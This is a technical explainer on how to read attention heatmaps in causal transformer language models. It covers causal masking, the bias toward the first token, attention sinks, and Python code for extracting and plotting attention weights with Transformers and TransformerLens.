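# Reading attention heatmaps in causal transformers, and why attention collects on the first token

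## What an attention heatmap shows

An attention heatmap is a square grid of coloured cells that shows, for one small component of a language model, how much the computation at each point in a text draws on each earlier point. Researchers plot these grids to study how information moves through a transformer, the standard neural network design for large language models. In most such models, the filled cells form a triangle because no point in the text can draw on a later one. The first column is often far brighter than the rest.

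### The model around the grid

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the words "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". A causal model works from left to right, using only earlier text.

The model processes and predicts tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special markers. Most English tokens correspond roughly to words, often with a space attached. Tokenizers split words in other languages into more pieces. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, so a heatmap of that title would have 27 rows. Many models also take a special marker at the start of the text, called the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. It stands for no word but occupies position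 1, so the first real word comes at position 2.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. An earlier draft of Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) gives a range of 12 to 96 or more layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector at each position, so at any depth that vector is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at each position into probabilities for the next token.

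The attention part of a layer has several attention heads working in parallel. The original transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), had 8 heads per layer. Each head worked with vectors of 64 numbers, while the main vector at each position had 512. The paper describes the layer as joining the 8 head outputs end to end and multiplying the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is mathematically the same as giving each head its own smaller output matrix and adding the 8 results into the stream. Each head's contribution is therefore a separate term in a sum, which justifies plotting one head alone.

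Each head has its own heatmap for each text. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads yields 144 heatmaps for a single sentence, and they can look quite different. A heatmap is therefore hard to interpret or reproduce without its layer and head numbers.

### From vectors to weights

Within a head, three learned matrices turn the residual stream at each position into three shorter vectors.

- The query vector represents the position when it is drawing information in. A position in this role is a query position.
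- The key vector represents the position when some query position may draw on it. A position in this role is a key position.
- The value vector is what the position contributes to the head's output when a query position does draw on it.

The head computes a query, a key and a value for each position, all from the same residual stream. Models also encode each token's place in the text, either in the stream or in the queries and keys, so a match between a query and a key can depend on word order as well as content.

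The query vector at position i is qᵢ, and the key and value vectors at position j are kⱼ and vⱼ. The head's calculation at position i is as follows.

1. It takes the dot product of qᵢ with each available key kⱼ (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up) and divides by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query or key. The result is the attention score of j for i.
2. It applies the softmax function to the scores: it raises the constant e to the power of each score, then divides each result by their total. The results are the attention weights. All of them lie between 0 and 1, and together they sum to 1.
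3. It multiplies each value vector vⱼ by its weight and adds up the products.
4. It multiplies that sum by the head's output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

For a whole text at once, stack the queries, keys and values as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V. The first three steps then become the formula of Vaswani and colleagues:

weights = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

output = weights × V

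The softmax normalizes each row of scores separately. In a causal model, row i leaves out the positions after i. The heatmap shows the resulting matrix of weights, with one cell per weight.

Suppose, for example, that d is 64 and a query's dot products with three keys are 0, 16 and 8. Dividing by √64, which is 8, gives scores of 0, 2 and 1. Raising e to those powers gives 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24.

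Without the division by 8, the second key would have taken 0.9997 of the weight. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, the number of entries in each vector, so longer vectors tend to produce larger dot products. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because they suspected that large dot products push the softmax into a region where its gradients (the signals training uses to adjust the model) are extremely small.

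### Reading a cell, a row and a column

*Transformer Internals*, a personal web page on the architecture, has a small made-up grid for the text "The cat sat on":

| Query position (row) | 1: The | 2: cat | 3: sat | 4: on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: The | 1.00 | | | |
| 2: cat | 0.20 | 0.80 | | |
| 3: sat | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.37 | |
| 4: on | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

From here on, rows are query positions, columns are key positions, and counting starts at 1. *Glossary*, a reference page for research on the internal workings of language models, uses the same layout. Python counts from 0, so position 1 in the text is index 0 in the code, and column index 1 of the weights selects the second token's column. The example has no BOS token. Including one would add a row at the top and a column on the left, and would move "The" to position 2.

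Each cell shows a single attention weight. The 0.55 in row 3, column 2 means that when the head updates position 3, "sat", it multiplies the value vector of position 2, "cat", by 0.55 before adding it to the sum. People usually say that "sat" attends to "cat" with weight 0.55. Brighter colours mean higher weights in this report, but some authors, including Jurafsky and Martin, use darker shades for higher weights.

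Each row shows all the weights a head uses to combine value vectors at one position. For "sat", the head adds 0.08 of the first value vector, 0.55 of the second and 0.37 of the third. The weights in a row sum to 1, so one can rise only if others fall. Jurafsky and Martin give a more linguistic example, a simplified drawing based on the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". In the row for "it", the high weights fall on "chicken" and "road", the two nouns that the pronoun could refer to. The weights in many real heads have no such clear meaning.

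A column shows how much attention one position receives from the whole text. Column sums can differ. In the table, the "cat" column adds up to 1.63 and the "on" column to 0.24. The columns together must add up to 4, because each of the four rows adds up to 1. Part of the difference between those two columns comes from the triangular shape of the heatmap, since three query positions can attend to "cat" and only one can attend to "on". A column that is bright from top to bottom means that many query positions, whatever their own token, put much of their weight on the same position.

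The labels on the axes are slightly misleading in deeper layers. In the first layer, the stream at position 2 holds little besides the token "cat" and perhaps its place in the text. By the tenth layer, other heads and feed-forward parts have added to it many times, and it may carry information about "The" as well. Elhage and colleagues believe that the stream at a position often sets aside room for tokens other than its own. A bright cell in the "cat" column thus means that the head draws on position 2, which is a weaker claim than that it draws on the word "cat". (Jurafsky and Martin also use "column" for the stack of layers above one token, which has nothing to do with the columns of a heatmap.)

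In a causal model, row i shows the computation at position i, where the final output is a prediction of token i+1. Jurafsky and Martin's diagram of the architecture has the input "So long and thanks for" along the bottom and the next tokens, starting with "long", along the top. In the table, the row labelled "cat" therefore helps to predict the next word, "sat". It cannot help to explain why "cat" appeared, since "cat" is already an input at that point. The last row is the place to start when looking for what contributed to the prediction of the word after "The cat sat on".

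The claim should also go no further than "helps to predict", because a head's output at position 2 stays in the residual stream there, and heads in later layers can use it at positions 3 and 4. A row in an early layer may therefore matter more for later words than for the next one.

### Scores and weights

Published work uses the word "score" for two different numbers. Jurafsky and Martin use it for the scaled dot product before softmax, as do Elhage and colleagues. *Transformer with Bidirectional Decoder for Speech Recognition* (2020) and McCormick's tutorial series *Patterns and Messages* use "attention scores" for the numbers after softmax, which multiply the value vectors. From here on, "score" means the number before softmax and "weight" means the number after it.

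You can usually tell whether a plot shows scores or weights, because scores can be negative and their rows have no fixed total. The difference matters because softmax keeps only how the scores in a row compare with each other. In the arithmetic above, a score of 2 became a weight of 0.67 because the other scores were 0 and 1. If the other two scores had both been 5, it would have become a weight of about 0.02. A high weight means that a key matched the query better than the other available keys did, but the match may still have been poor.

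### Where a head reads and what it copies

The query and key vectors determine which positions a head reads from, while the value vectors and the output matrix determine what it copies into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues treat these as two separable computations, and McCormick bases his tutorials on the same division. He suggests multiplying each value vector by the output matrix first, which gives every position a "message". The attention weights then determine only how much of each message reaches the query position. A heatmap shows these weights but not the content of the messages.

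Elhage and colleagues found a side effect of this division in very small models with one layer of attention and no feed-forward part. Suppose a head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". In both cases the head reads from "keep", and the message from "keep" is the same whether the query position holds "in" or "at". So the head must also make the incorrect phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The heatmap for this head would have bright cells where the rows for "in" and "at" meet the column for "keep", but those cells wouldn't show which words, if any, the message makes more likely.

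The grid also doesn't show how large each message is. A row might put a weight of 0.9 on a position whose message has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 on a position whose message has length 5. The bright cell then adds a vector of length 0.09 to the stream, while the dim cell adds one of length 0.5, more than five times as long.

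## Why the heatmap of a causal model is a triangle

The grid for "The cat sat on" has ten filled cells and six blank ones. In every blank cell, the key position comes after the query position, as in row 2, column 3. These cells are blank because a rule called the causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The rule exists because of how developers train language models.

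### Training every position at once

During training, the model receives real text and has to predict each token from the tokens before it. At position 2, which holds "cat", the correct prediction is "sat", which is already in the input at position 3. If position 2 could attend to position 3, a head could copy the answer, and the model would reach a very low training error without learning much about language. It would then fail at writing text, because the next token wouldn't exist yet to be copied.

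Developers could avoid this by running the model on "The", then on "The cat", then on "The cat sat", and so on, but every prediction would need a separate pass. The mask gives the same result in one pass, because each position draws only on its own token and the ones before it. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, trained small models on chunks of 2,048 tokens. Their training loss has one term for each token from the second to the last, so a single pass over a chunk yields 2,047 predictions to learn from. Recurrent networks, the leading design before the transformer, also predict from left to right, but each step needs the result of the previous one. Vaswani and colleagues wanted to remove that bottleneck.

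Every layer needs the mask in its attention part, but not in its feed-forward part. If the first layer moved information from position 3 to position 2, later layers could read it from the residual stream at position 2 even if they were masked.

The mask stays in place after training. A model processes a user's whole prompt in one parallel pass, and Modular's programming tutorial *Causal masking* points out that without a mask, later words in the prompt would change the vectors at earlier positions, which never happened in training. With the mask, adding text at the end leaves the earlier rows unchanged, so the heatmap of "The cat sat" is the top-left corner of the heatmap that the same head produces for "The cat sat on". The mask also lets a model store the keys and values of past tokens in a KV cache and reuse them for each new token.

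### Masking the scores

Vaswani and colleagues implemented the rule by setting the scores of all forbidden pairs to minus infinity before the softmax. Gu and colleagues write the same step as the addition of a mask matrix M:

weights = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M)

The mask M has 0 on and below the diagonal and −∞ above it. Adding M to the scores leaves the allowed ones unchanged and turns the forbidden ones into −∞. Because e raised to −∞ is 0, each forbidden key gets a weight of exactly 0 and adds nothing to the softmax denominator, so the allowed weights in each row still sum to 1. Some papers, such as *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), show no mask and instead stop the softmax sum at position i, which gives identical weights.

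If the query in row 3 of a four-token text has scores of 2, 0 and 1 for the three allowed keys and 3 for the future key at position 4, the exponentials are 7.39, 1, 2.72 and 20.09.

| Row 3 | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 (future) | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | |
| Weight with no mask | 0.237 | 0.032 | 0.087 | 0.644 | 1 |
| Weight if key 4 is set to 0 after softmax | 0.237 | 0.032 | 0.087 | 0 | 0.356 |
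| Weight if key 4 is masked before softmax | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0 | 1 |

Without a mask, key 4, the future key, would get almost two thirds of the row's attention weight. Setting its weight to 0 after the softmax removes its value vector from the sum, but the other three weights are still too small because the softmax divided them by a total that includes key 4. The head's output is then only 36% of its proper size. If key 4 had a score of −3, the three allowed weights would instead add up to 0.996. The length of the output at position 3 therefore depends on the token at position 4, and the model could learn to use that information during training.

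Dividing the third row of the table by its sum restores the correct weights; for example, 0.237 / 0.356 is 0.665 again. Thomas (2025) describes this method of applying softmax, masking and then normalizing again in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 9*, and finds it ugly compared with masking the scores first. The two methods give the same result in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them differ on a computer. If the future score were 200 above the allowed ones, the allowed weights would round to 0 in 32-bit floating point, and the second normalization would divide 0 by 0.

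The softmax gives every finite score a positive weight. A dark cell below the diagonal is therefore a weak match, sometimes so weak that the computer rounded its weight to 0, while a cell above the diagonal is 0 because the mask blocks it. An easy check on any code that produces a heatmap is whether every cell above the diagonal is 0. LeanDojo's *BugZoo* has an example of a reversed mask, which blocks the past and present and leaves the future open. Its heatmap would have filled cells only above the diagonal, and its last row would have no valid weights because the last token has no allowed key.

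A head's queries can match later keys even though that half of the heatmap is blank. The query and key matrices produce a score for any pair of positions, including pairs the model never uses. *Compactor* (2025), a paper on shrinking the KV cache, removed the mask from three heads in layer 16 of Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, and found vertical and diagonal stripes above the diagonal too.

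### Why the early rows look brighter

Row 1 has one allowed cell, and a softmax over a single score always gives 1. The top-left cell is therefore at full brightness for every head and every text.

Row i has i allowed cells. If a head spread its attention evenly, each of them would get 1/i, which is 0.5 in row 2, 0.25 in row 4 and about 0.016 in row 64. So the same colour means different things in different rows. A weight of 0.3 is less than an even share in row 3, but about 19 times an even share in row 64.

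In the made-up grid for "The cat sat on", the brightest cells in rows 2, 3 and 4 are 0.80, 0.55 and 0.41. Multiplying each weight by its row number gives 1.60, 1.65 and 1.64 times an even share, which shows no downward trend, though the raw weights might make the head appear to lose focus as the text goes on. This multiple is also flawed, because its maximum is the row number. A head that puts all its weight on one key scores 2 in row 2 and 64 in row 64.

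An untrained model also produces roughly this even spread. Chowdhury (2026) explains in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* that queries and keys are random before training, so their dot products average about 0 and each weight in row i has an expected value of 1/i. Rotary position embedding, a common method that encodes word order by rotating the queries and keys, doesn't change this, because a rotated random vector has the same distribution as the original. A large and consistent departure from 1/i therefore comes from training.

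### The head start of column 1

Here is the heatmap of a head with equal scores everywhere, for four tokens:

| Query position (row) | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | | | |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | | |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Column sum | 2.08 | 1.08 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Column sum / 4 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

Within each row the head has no preference, and yet column 1 gets eight times as much attention as column 4. For a text of T tokens, the average weight in column 1 is

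(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T) / T

which is 0.52 for 4 tokens, 0.074 for 64 and 0.004 for 2,048. The exact figure depends on the mask. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) analyses a variant in which no position after the first may attend to itself, and there the average rises to 0.71 for 4 tokens and 0.09 for 64.

Column averages are especially easy to misread when the text is short. In the grid for "The cat sat on", the weights in column 1 are 1.00, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.07. Every weight below row 1 is far less than an even share, but the column still averages 0.34 because of the compulsory 1 at the top. Gu and colleagues count a head as having a sink on the first token when this average exceeds 0.3, and they fix the length of the text (at 64 tokens, for example) when they compare models. At 64 tokens, the threshold is about four times the average that evenly spread attention would produce, and the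 compulsory 1 adds only 0.016 to the average.

Engineers who compress the KV cache ran into the same bias, because several of their methods rank tokens by column sums and keep the highest. He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ZipCache*, attribute it to early columns having more cells and early rows having larger weights. They gave LLaMA3-8B a prompt with worked maths examples followed by the actual question. The question's tokens ranked as unimportant by column sum, but as important when each sum was divided by the number of nonzero cells in its column.

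That correction fully addresses only the first cause. In the equal-score table, dividing the four column sums by 4, 3, 2 and 1 gives 0.52, 0.36, 0.29 and 0.25, so column 1 is still about twice column 4. *AhaKV* (2025) instead adds up only the most recent rows. With rows 3 and 4 alone, columns 1 to 3 tie at 0.58, and only column 4 is lower, because row 3 cannot attend to it. For the same reason, the lower rows are a better guide when reading a heatmap by eye.

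The mask alone can brighten only the top of the first column. When all scores are equal, column 1 fades towards the bottom like the other columns, and in row 64 all 64 unmasked columns have the same weight of 0.016. If column 1 is still much brighter than its neighbours in the bottom rows, the head's scores must be higher for position 1.

### Position 1 receives nothing from other positions

Position 1 attends only to itself, so no head in any layer can bring it information from another token. Each head adds the message from position 1 to the stream at position 1, with a weight of 1, and the feed-forward parts transform the result. Gu and colleagues conclude that the vector there depends only on the first token's embedding (its initial vector).

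The axis label of column 1 is therefore accurate at every depth. Even in a deep layer, the "The" column carries no information about "cat", although the "cat" column may carry information about "The". If the text starts with a BOS token, the stream at position 1 is the same in every text, and so are the key and value that each head computes from it. In each head, a later position always receives the same vector from BOS, scaled by an attention weight that can vary with the text.

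Position 1 is the only position that every query position, or row of the heatmap, can read from. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, Lee (2025) stresses this asymmetry, which makes position 1 a natural candidate for a sink. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) draw the mask as a network of arrows from each key position to the query positions that can read from it. They call position 1 a "center node" because following the arrows from it can lead to every other position.

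Arrows can also form chains through several layers. Suppose all scores are equal in each of two consecutive layers. In the second layer, position 4 takes an even average of positions 1 to 4, each of which is already an average over its own row of the first layer. Position 1's share of the result is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4, or 0.52, which equals the column average above. Neither heatmap shows this share, because the last row of each is flat at 0.25. Wu and colleagues proved that in a model with only attention, and with suitable limits on its matrices, position 1's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows.

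Real models do not go that far, mainly because the residual stream keeps each position's earlier content and adds the attention output to it. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) included the residual stream in the calculation and compared the predicted influence of each input position with measurements in trained models. Including it reduced the average gap between the predicted and measured profiles from 0.62 to 0.09 over 30 combinations of model and dataset (on the Wasserstein distance, where 0 is a perfect match). In many of these profiles, early and recent positions both have more influence than the middle of the text.

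### Shapes from other masks

Some models use a different mask, which gives their heatmaps a different outline. The grids below are for six tokens and mark each allowed cell with a square.

```
Causal         Window of 3    Two documents  Prefix of 3
■ · · · · ·    ■ · · · · ·    ■ · · · · ·    ■ ■ ■ · · ·
■ ■ · · · ·    ■ ■ · · · ·    ■ ■ · · · ·    ■ ■ ■ · · ·
■ ■ ■ · · ·    ■ ■ ■ · · ·    ■ ■ ■ · · ·    ■ ■ ■ · · ·
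■ ■ ■ ■ · ·    · ■ ■ ■ · ·    · · · ■ · ·    ■ ■ ■ ■ · ·
■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ·    · · ■ ■ ■ ·    · · · ■ ■ ·    ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ·
■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■    · · · ■ ■ ■    · · · ■ ■ ■    ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■
```

In each case, an even share is 1 divided by the number of allowed cells in the row, so the 1/i baseline applies only to the first grid.

A sliding window lets each position attend only to the most recent few, which leaves a band along the diagonal. Column 1 ends where the window moves past it, and from then on every row has the same number of cells, so the even share stays constant. Definitions of window size differ by one cell. Wu and colleagues include the position itself, so a window of 3 gives three cells per row. In NVIDIA's documentation page *nemo automodel.components.attention.flex attention*, the window size is the maximum distance to an earlier key, so a window of 3 gives four. Information from position 1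 can still travel beyond the window over several layers. With 8 cells per row, it can move up to 7 positions per layer and reach position 64 after 9 layers.

To avoid wasting space during training, developers join many documents end to end and cut the result into chunks of equal length. A plain causal mask lets tokens attend to unrelated documents earlier in the chunk, so the heatmap is still one large triangle. A document mask prevents this, leaving a row of smaller triangles down the diagonal. NVIDIA's *flex attention* describes a function that builds such a mask from the markers at the end of each document. Each small triangle starts with an attention weight that must be 1, because the first position of a document can attend only to itself, like position 1 in an ordinary text.

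A bidirectional prefix gives a filled square in the top-left corner. The prefix tokens all attend to one another, and later tokens follow the causal rule. This doesn't reveal any token the model is trained to predict, as long as the loss excludes the prefix. Gu and colleagues trained a model with a 5-token prefix and started the loss at the sixth token. Row 1 has one cell for each prefix token, so its first weight can be well below 1, and position 1 can take in information from the rest of the prefix.

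Models can also combine these rules. For example, users of PyTorch, a neural network library, ask for a sliding window together with a document mask. With both, the heatmap has a separate band inside each document's triangle.

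## Extracting and plotting the attention weights

Two open-source Python libraries cover most heatmap work. Hugging Face's Transformers loads and runs most openly available language models. TransformerLens wraps the same models for research on their internals and names each set of numbers inside a layer. Both can return attention weights, but Transformers needs a change to its default settings first.

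### Getting the weights

A program that follows the attention formula step by step builds the whole grid of weights in memory. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* identifies this as the bottleneck that slows basic attention. Fused kernels, processor routines that combine several steps into one, avoid building the grid. FlashAttention-2, for example, splits the calculation into small blocks and uses fast on-chip memory.

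For each query, a kernel of this kind works through the keys one block at a time. It keeps a running total of the exponentials and a running sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its exponential, and discards each block's scores after using them. After the last block, it divides the sum by the total, which gives the head's correct output without ever storing the full grid. (Real kernels also subtract the highest score so far, to keep the exponentials from overflowing.) In the earlier example with scores of 0, 2 and 1, the total is 8.39 after two keys and 11.11 after three. The first weight is 1/11.11, but a kernel that takes one key per block has already discarded the first score by the time it reaches that total.

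Transformers uses a backend called SDPA by default, which can pick a fused kernel. The setting that returns the grid is "eager", the plain implementation:

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name = "openai-community/gpt2"
text = "The cat sat on"
tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    name, attn_implementation="eager")

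inputs = tok(text, return_tensors="pt")
with torch.no_grad():
    out = model(**inputs, output_attentions=True)

A = out.attentions[5][0, 3]   # layer 5, text 0, head 3
```

For a model already in memory, `model.set_attn_implementation("eager")` has the same effect. If SDPA is still on, requesting the weights may raise an error or return nothing, depending on the library version.

According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, `out.attentions` contains one tensor (a multi-dimensional array) of post-softmax weights per layer, with shape (batch, heads, sequence, sequence). The first sequence axis is the query position and the second is the key position. Layers and heads count from 0, so the last line selects the fourth head of the sixth layer, which researchers usually write as head 5.3.

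The equivalent in TransformerLens is:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(name)
hook = "blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern"
logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(text, names_filter=hook)

P = cache[hook]
A = P[0, 3] if P.ndim == 4 else P[3]
```

Many tutorials still load models with `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained`, but TransformerLens has recommended `TransformerBridge` for new code since version 3. The bridge switches to eager attention automatically. In 32-bit arithmetic, its results differ by about 0.001 from those of a model running on SDPA, a gap that TransformerLens attributes to the order of operations in the kernels.

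TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `hook_attn_scores` for the scores before softmax and `hook_pattern` for the weights after it. It gives the pattern three dimensions, omitting the batch, but the tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* indexes the same hook with the batch first. The last line of the code above handles both cases.

The tutorial also points out a confusing pair of names. Some code calls the query position "dst" (destination) and the key position "src" (source), because information moves from the key to the query, even though people say that the query attends to the key. Two quick tests catch a swapped axis or a broken mask:

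```python
print(A.sum(dim=-1))      # every row should add up to 1
print(A.triu(1).max())    # above the diagonal: should be 0
```

The second test is especially useful if you supply your own mask. Hugging Face describes the common mistake of writing the mask as 1 for allowed keys and 0 for forbidden ones. Eager attention adds the mask to the scores, so this only raises the allowed scores by 1 and leaves the forbidden keys in the softmax. The heatmap then has nonzero weights across the full square. If the scores are otherwise equal, the cells on and below the diagonal are e (about 2.72) times as bright as the other cells in their row.

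One pass over the finished text produces the whole grid, whereas generating text with a KV cache computes only the newest row at each step.

### Memory

The grid grows with the square of the text's length. For N tokens, the weights of all heads take

layers × heads × N² × bytes per number

Llama 3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads. For a 10,000-token prompt, at 2 bytes per number, its attention weights take up about 205 GB, compared with about 16 GB for the model's own parameters. The attention weights for a single layer take up 6.4 GB, and those for a single head take up 0.2 GB. Almost half of this space holds the zeros above the diagonal.

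TransformerLens' *The Hook System* recommends the `names_filter` argument for saving memory. Using it to keep only the chosen layer's attention weights cuts the stored data from 205 GB to 6.4 GB. Eager attention still computes every layer's weights in turn, so the processor needs enough memory for at least one layer's weights.

For longer prompts, a few rows are often enough. These can be computed by saving the queries and keys of one layer and calculating the weights only for the query positions of interest. One row of 10,000 weights takes only 20 KB per head. In models with rotary position embedding, queries and keys saved before the rotation need to be rotated first.

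### Checking the input

The two code samples above return grids of different sizes for the same text. The GPT-2 tokenizer in Transformers adds no BOS token, so the first grid is 4 by 4. TransformerLens adds one at the start, so the second is 5 by 5. It does this by default, even for models trained without one, on the grounds that heads tend to use the first position as a resting state.

Tokenizers also differ from model to model. The code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026) asks most tokenizers to add a BOS token automatically, but not those of OLMo, Qwen3 and Phi. The reliable check is to print the tokens that the model actually received and look at the first few. Mistakes at this stage also leave marks in the heatmap:

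| Input | What the heatmap looks like |
|---|---|
| BOS token missing | Row 1 and column 1 have an ordinary word as their label |
| BOS token twice | The first two rows and columns have the same label, often with two bright stripes side by side |
| Left padding, with a padding mask | Dark columns on the left, and a triangle that starts further down the diagonal |
| Left padding, no padding mask | Columns of pad tokens on the left, often with the stripe on one of them |

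Without a BOS token, the heatmap is easy to misread. A bright first column labelled "The" suggests that the head attends to that particular word, when any word in that position might have received the same attention. If the model was always trained with a BOS token, leaving it out can also weaken the column. An unwanted BOS token causes a different error. When someone tokenizes a fragment of a longer prompt, TransformerLens adds a BOS token unless the user passes `prepend_bos=False`, and the extra token shifts every position in the fragment by one.

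A second BOS token usually comes from a chat template, which turns a conversation into a single text with markers for each speaker. Many templates already include the BOS token, and the tokenizer then adds another. Passing `add_special_tokens=False` when tokenizing the template's output prevents the duplicate.

In a model with rotary position embedding, the two BOS positions have the same vector at every layer. They start with the same embedding, and position 2 can only average the value vectors of positions 1 and 2, which are identical. Their keys differ only by one position's rotation, so their scores are likely to be close. If the scores are equal, a weight of 0.90 on a single BOS token becomes 0.47 on each of two, and the total weight on all other tokens falls from 0.10 to 0.05.

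When texts of different lengths go through the model together, the tokenizer adds pad tokens to the shorter ones. Left padding puts these at the front. If a 4-token text has 3 pad tokens before it, its first real token is at index 3, and `A[:, 0]` contains the attention to a pad token. The rows of the pad tokens have no allowed keys, so their contents are meaningless. Depending on the software, they may contain zeros, uniform weights or NaNs.

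The simplest solution is to run one text at a time. Otherwise, the tokenizer's attention mask has a 1 for each real token and a 0 for each pad token, and it can crop the grid:

```python
keep = inputs["attention_mask"][0].bool()
A = A[keep][:, keep]
```

Padding may not be recognizable from the token labels alone, because GPT-2 has no pad token and many users pad with its end-of-text token, which is also its BOS token. A left-padded text then appears to start with several BOS tokens. The attention mask shows which of them are padding.

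### Drawing the grid

The following code draws one head from the Transformers example:

```python
import matplotlib.pyplot as plt

tokens = tok.convert_ids_to_tokens(inputs["input_ids"][0])
labels = [f"{i + 1}: {t}" for i, t in enumerate(tokens)]

fig, ax = plt.subplots()
im = ax.imshow(A.float().cpu(), vmin=0, vmax=1)
ax.set_xticks(range(len(labels)), labels, rotation=90)
ax.set_yticks(range(len(labels)), labels)
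ax.set_xlabel("Key position")
ax.set_ylabel("Query position")
ax.set_title("GPT-2, head 5.3")
fig.colorbar(im)
```

If pad tokens are cropped from the grid, the list of tokens needs the same crop. For a grid from TransformerLens, `bridge.to_str_tokens(text)` returns the matching tokens, including the BOS token.

The labels should never come from splitting the text at spaces. The *50 lines* tutorial gives the example of " ethernet", which GPT-2 splits into " ether" and "net". With one label per word, every later label would be one position off. "hello", " hello" and "Hello" are also three different tokens, and a leading space, which GPT-2's tokenizer prints as "Ġ", can change which earlier tokens a head matches. Position numbers in the labels help distinguish repeated tokens.

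The `vmin` and `vmax` settings fix the colour range. Without them, the plotting library scales the colours to the lowest and highest values in each image. For a full causal grid of two or more tokens, this scaling makes no difference, because the top-left cell is always 1 and the cells above the diagonal are 0. But if you crop out the first row and column, it can make a head with a maximum of 0.05 look as bright as one with a maximum of 0.95. It's best to use the same range for all heads in a figure and to print the colour bar.

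It helps to look at heads one at a time before averaging them, because an average can hide what a single head does. Suppose that in some row, 11 of a layer's 12 heads put 0.95 on the first token and nothing on the previous token, while the twelfth puts 0.90 on the previous token. The previous token's average weight is then 0.075, and the layer seems to do little besides attend to the first token. Averaging can also create patterns that no head has. If one head puts all its weight on position 2 and another puts all its weight on position 3, their average is an even split between the two. CircuitsVis, an interactive viewer that the tutorial recommends, shows each head in a layer separately.

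Even one head can combine unrelated patterns. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a viewer for single heads and uses it on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. One early head attended from the second piece of a year to the first (from "776" to "1"), from later to earlier pieces of long words, and from each line break to a previous one. Earlier work had described only the head's line-break behaviour.

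For this reason, one heatmap of one text is a weak basis for naming a head. The blog post *Attention sink* identifies heads in GPT-2 that, given a sequence of 25 random tokens twice in a row, strongly link the second copy to the first. On 128 tokens of ordinary text, the same heads put most of their attention on the first token. Plotting several kinds of text for each head takes little effort and guards against mislabeling it.

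### When the first column drowns out the rest

Many heatmaps have a bright first column and almost nothing visible elsewhere. Different ways of bringing out the rest can give very different impressions of the same weights. In the table below, row A has weights of 0.90, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.02 on four keys, and row B has weights of 0.10, 0.18, 0.54 and 0.18. Each table entry is the cell's position on the colour scale, from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest).

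| View | Row A | Row B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear scale from 0 to 1 | 0.90, 0.02, 0.06, 0.02 | 0.10, 0.18, 0.54, 0.18 |
| Log scale from 0.001 to 1 | 0.98, 0.43, 0.59, 0.43 | 0.67, 0.75, 0.91, 0.75 |
| Column 1 hidden, linear scale from 0 to 0.6 | –, 0.03, 0.10, 0.03 | –, 0.30, 0.90, 0.30 |
| Column 1 hidden, each row renormalised | –, 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | –, 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 |

The linear scale shows the attention weights accurately, but the last three cells of row A are all nearly black. It is still the right plot to start with because it shows how much of the head's attention the other tokens receive.

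A log scale makes small weights visible while keeping the first column in view. But brightness is no longer proportional to weight. In row A, the third cell is more than half as bright as the first, with a fifteenth of its weight. Brightness also depends on where the scale starts. If it started at 0.000001 instead of 0.001, the same cell would have a brightness of 0.80. A log scale cannot show 0, so the masked cells need a separate colour.

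Hiding the column without changing the other weights keeps the rows comparable, and row A correctly appears much dimmer than row B. But the plot no longer shows where the rest of row A's weight went.

Renormalising divides the remaining weights in each row by their sum. In row A, that sum is 0.10, so the weights become 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20. The head now appears to attend mostly to the third key, though only 0.10 of its attention went to these three keys. Row B gives the same renormalised weights, even though its sum is 0.90.

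The renormalised weights are those the head would have produced from the same scores if the mask had also blocked position 1. They show which of the other tokens get the most weight, but not how much the head draws on them. Renormalising also creates an artefact at the top of the plot, where row 1 is empty and the only remaining cell in row 2 is always 1.

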